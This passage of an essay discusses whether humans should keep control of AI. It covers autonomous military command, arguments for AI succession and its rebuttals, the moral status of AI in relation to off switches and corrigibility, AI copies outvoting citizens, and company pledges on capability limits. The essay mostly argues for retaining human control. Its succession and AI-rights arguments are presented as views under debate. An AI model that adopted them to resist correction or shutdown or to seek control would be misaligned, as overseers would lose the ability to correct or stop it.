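An AI that commanded a whole force would choose targets, move units and respond to the enemy's systems within seconds. A government could order it to stop, but stopping in the middle of a battle might lose the war. People would need command most during a war, but they could safely take it back only in peacetime.

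An automated army would also remove the people who could enforce the order. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball fears that whole states could stop depending on soldiers and police officers. If a general used a machine army to defy an elected government, the government would have no soldiers to appeal to. Command of a largely automated force therefore fails the test even if every system works as designed.

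Countries might still feel forced to hand control to machines. Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy if adversaries used them first. He also says he risked Anthropic's future by refusing to let its existing models be used in such weapons. Once one side had handed command to machines, the other would be at a disadvantage if it waited, and neither could safely go back alone. So countries would have to agree on limits before either side adopted such a system.

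### Machines as successors

Some thinkers would not consider it a loss if machines took control. The roboticist Hans Moravec has described intelligent machines as the children of human minds. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than fear it. *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) explains the idea's appeal before rejecting it. On this view, if machines become better than people at almost everything, standing in their way looks selfish, and perhaps even wrong. People have filled the world with injustice and suffering, so machines could hardly do worse. Giving up the responsibility would also be a relief.

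Parents give way to their children because parents die. A species doesn't have to die, so comparing them to our children, though appealing, is a poor argument for handing machines control. Greater ability also gives machines only a weak claim to rule, just as being cleverer than your neighbours gives you no right to their house.

Stewart himself objects that only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain, fear and love. Without these, he argues, a machine could imitate ethics, as a psychopath imitates empathy, but would drop it when its calculations changed. He claims that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate such a nervous system, but he can't establish that for all future engineering. Feeling pain also hasn't made people reliable guardians of others. Persuasion's *Yes, Human Beings Are Exceptional* defends humanity's special status but still calls factory farming, in which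 billions of animals suffer each year, a moral atrocity.

A narrower version of Stewart's point is more persuasive. If machines feel nothing, a world of only machines might contain nobody for whom anything could go well or badly. Anyone who welcomes succession needs good reason to think the successors would have experiences worth having, and nobody yet knows how to find out whether they would.

Supporters of succession can answer that preferring humans just because they are human is a prejudice, like racism. *Yes, Human Beings Are Exceptional* replies to the same charge about preferring humans to animals. It argues that racism is evil because it treats superficial differences such as skin colour as if they affected moral worth, so the question is whether the qualities that make people human do affect it. If machines had those qualities too, this argument would no longer justify preferring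 humans.

Ball accepts the label "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that civilisation remains a "human conversation" because people built it, though AI may join. The Salient's critic agrees with the conclusion but finds no theory of value behind it. That objection seems fair, since having built civilisation doesn't explain why people's descendants should run it for ever. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland offers a religious basis instead, telling Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". This will persuade people who share his faith.

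People can object to rule by machines on the grounds of self-government, without claiming to be superior or deciding how much machines matter. Norwegians, for example, ended their union with Sweden in 1905 without having to believe that Swedes were worth less than they were. But if self-government is valuable for people, a machine with its own interests and experiences might also have a claim to it.

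Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, observes that Bostrom and Russell write as if more control over AI were always better. Yet controlling another person is ethically troubling, while self-control is widely considered a virtue. Controlling an AI system may be more like self-control if the system is in effect an extension of its user. But the more a robot resembles a person, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, at least because of what that wish represents.

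If some AI system were a moral subject, off switches and training to accept correction would be much harder to justify. But some control over persons is acceptable, as when parents restrict their children or courts restrict dangerous adults, for limited purposes and under rules. And if owning such a machine were wrong, people should stop owning it, but it wouldn't follow that they should obey it.

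Copying AI systems makes even a fair settlement difficult. Suppose a country with 50 million voters recognised an AI system as a citizen, and its developer then ran 200 million copies. If each copy had a vote, people would lose control of their government in an ordinary, lawful election. Such questions would be much easier to settle before anyone builds machines that might have these claims.

### Would people refuse?

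On 30 November, the day Britain's prime minister called for international agreement on human control, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the statement commits the company never to build superintelligence if doing so would mean surrendering humanity's control over its future. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it went too far beyond human understanding. The company wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

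OpenAI proposes measuring progress towards the limits with perplexity, a score that is lower the better a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

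On the same day, Amodei proposed a law that would also bind companies that had made no promise. It would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model, and it would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

The companies have also delayed some of their own work. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, according to NDTV Profit, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are better evidence of intent than the slogans Amodei complained about, though a delay of a few weeks is a small sacrifice compared with giving up superintelligence.

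Competition, however, pushes people towards handing over control, as it does when firms drop human review. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball warns that competition could make people lose their leading place in world commerce. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations have done well by giving more of themselves to AI. Mowshowitz thinks the AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

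People asked to press Klein's button might well refuse, but they are more likely to face a series of smaller choices about permits, cars and interest rates. Each choice can pass the reversibility test even if the whole series fails it. A government that has delegated 20 services to AI may be able to take back any one of them, because staff from the other 19 can help. But if all 20 run on the same model that turns out to be faulty, the government would need to take them all back at once. It could test whether it can do this by running several services without AI on the same day, once a year.
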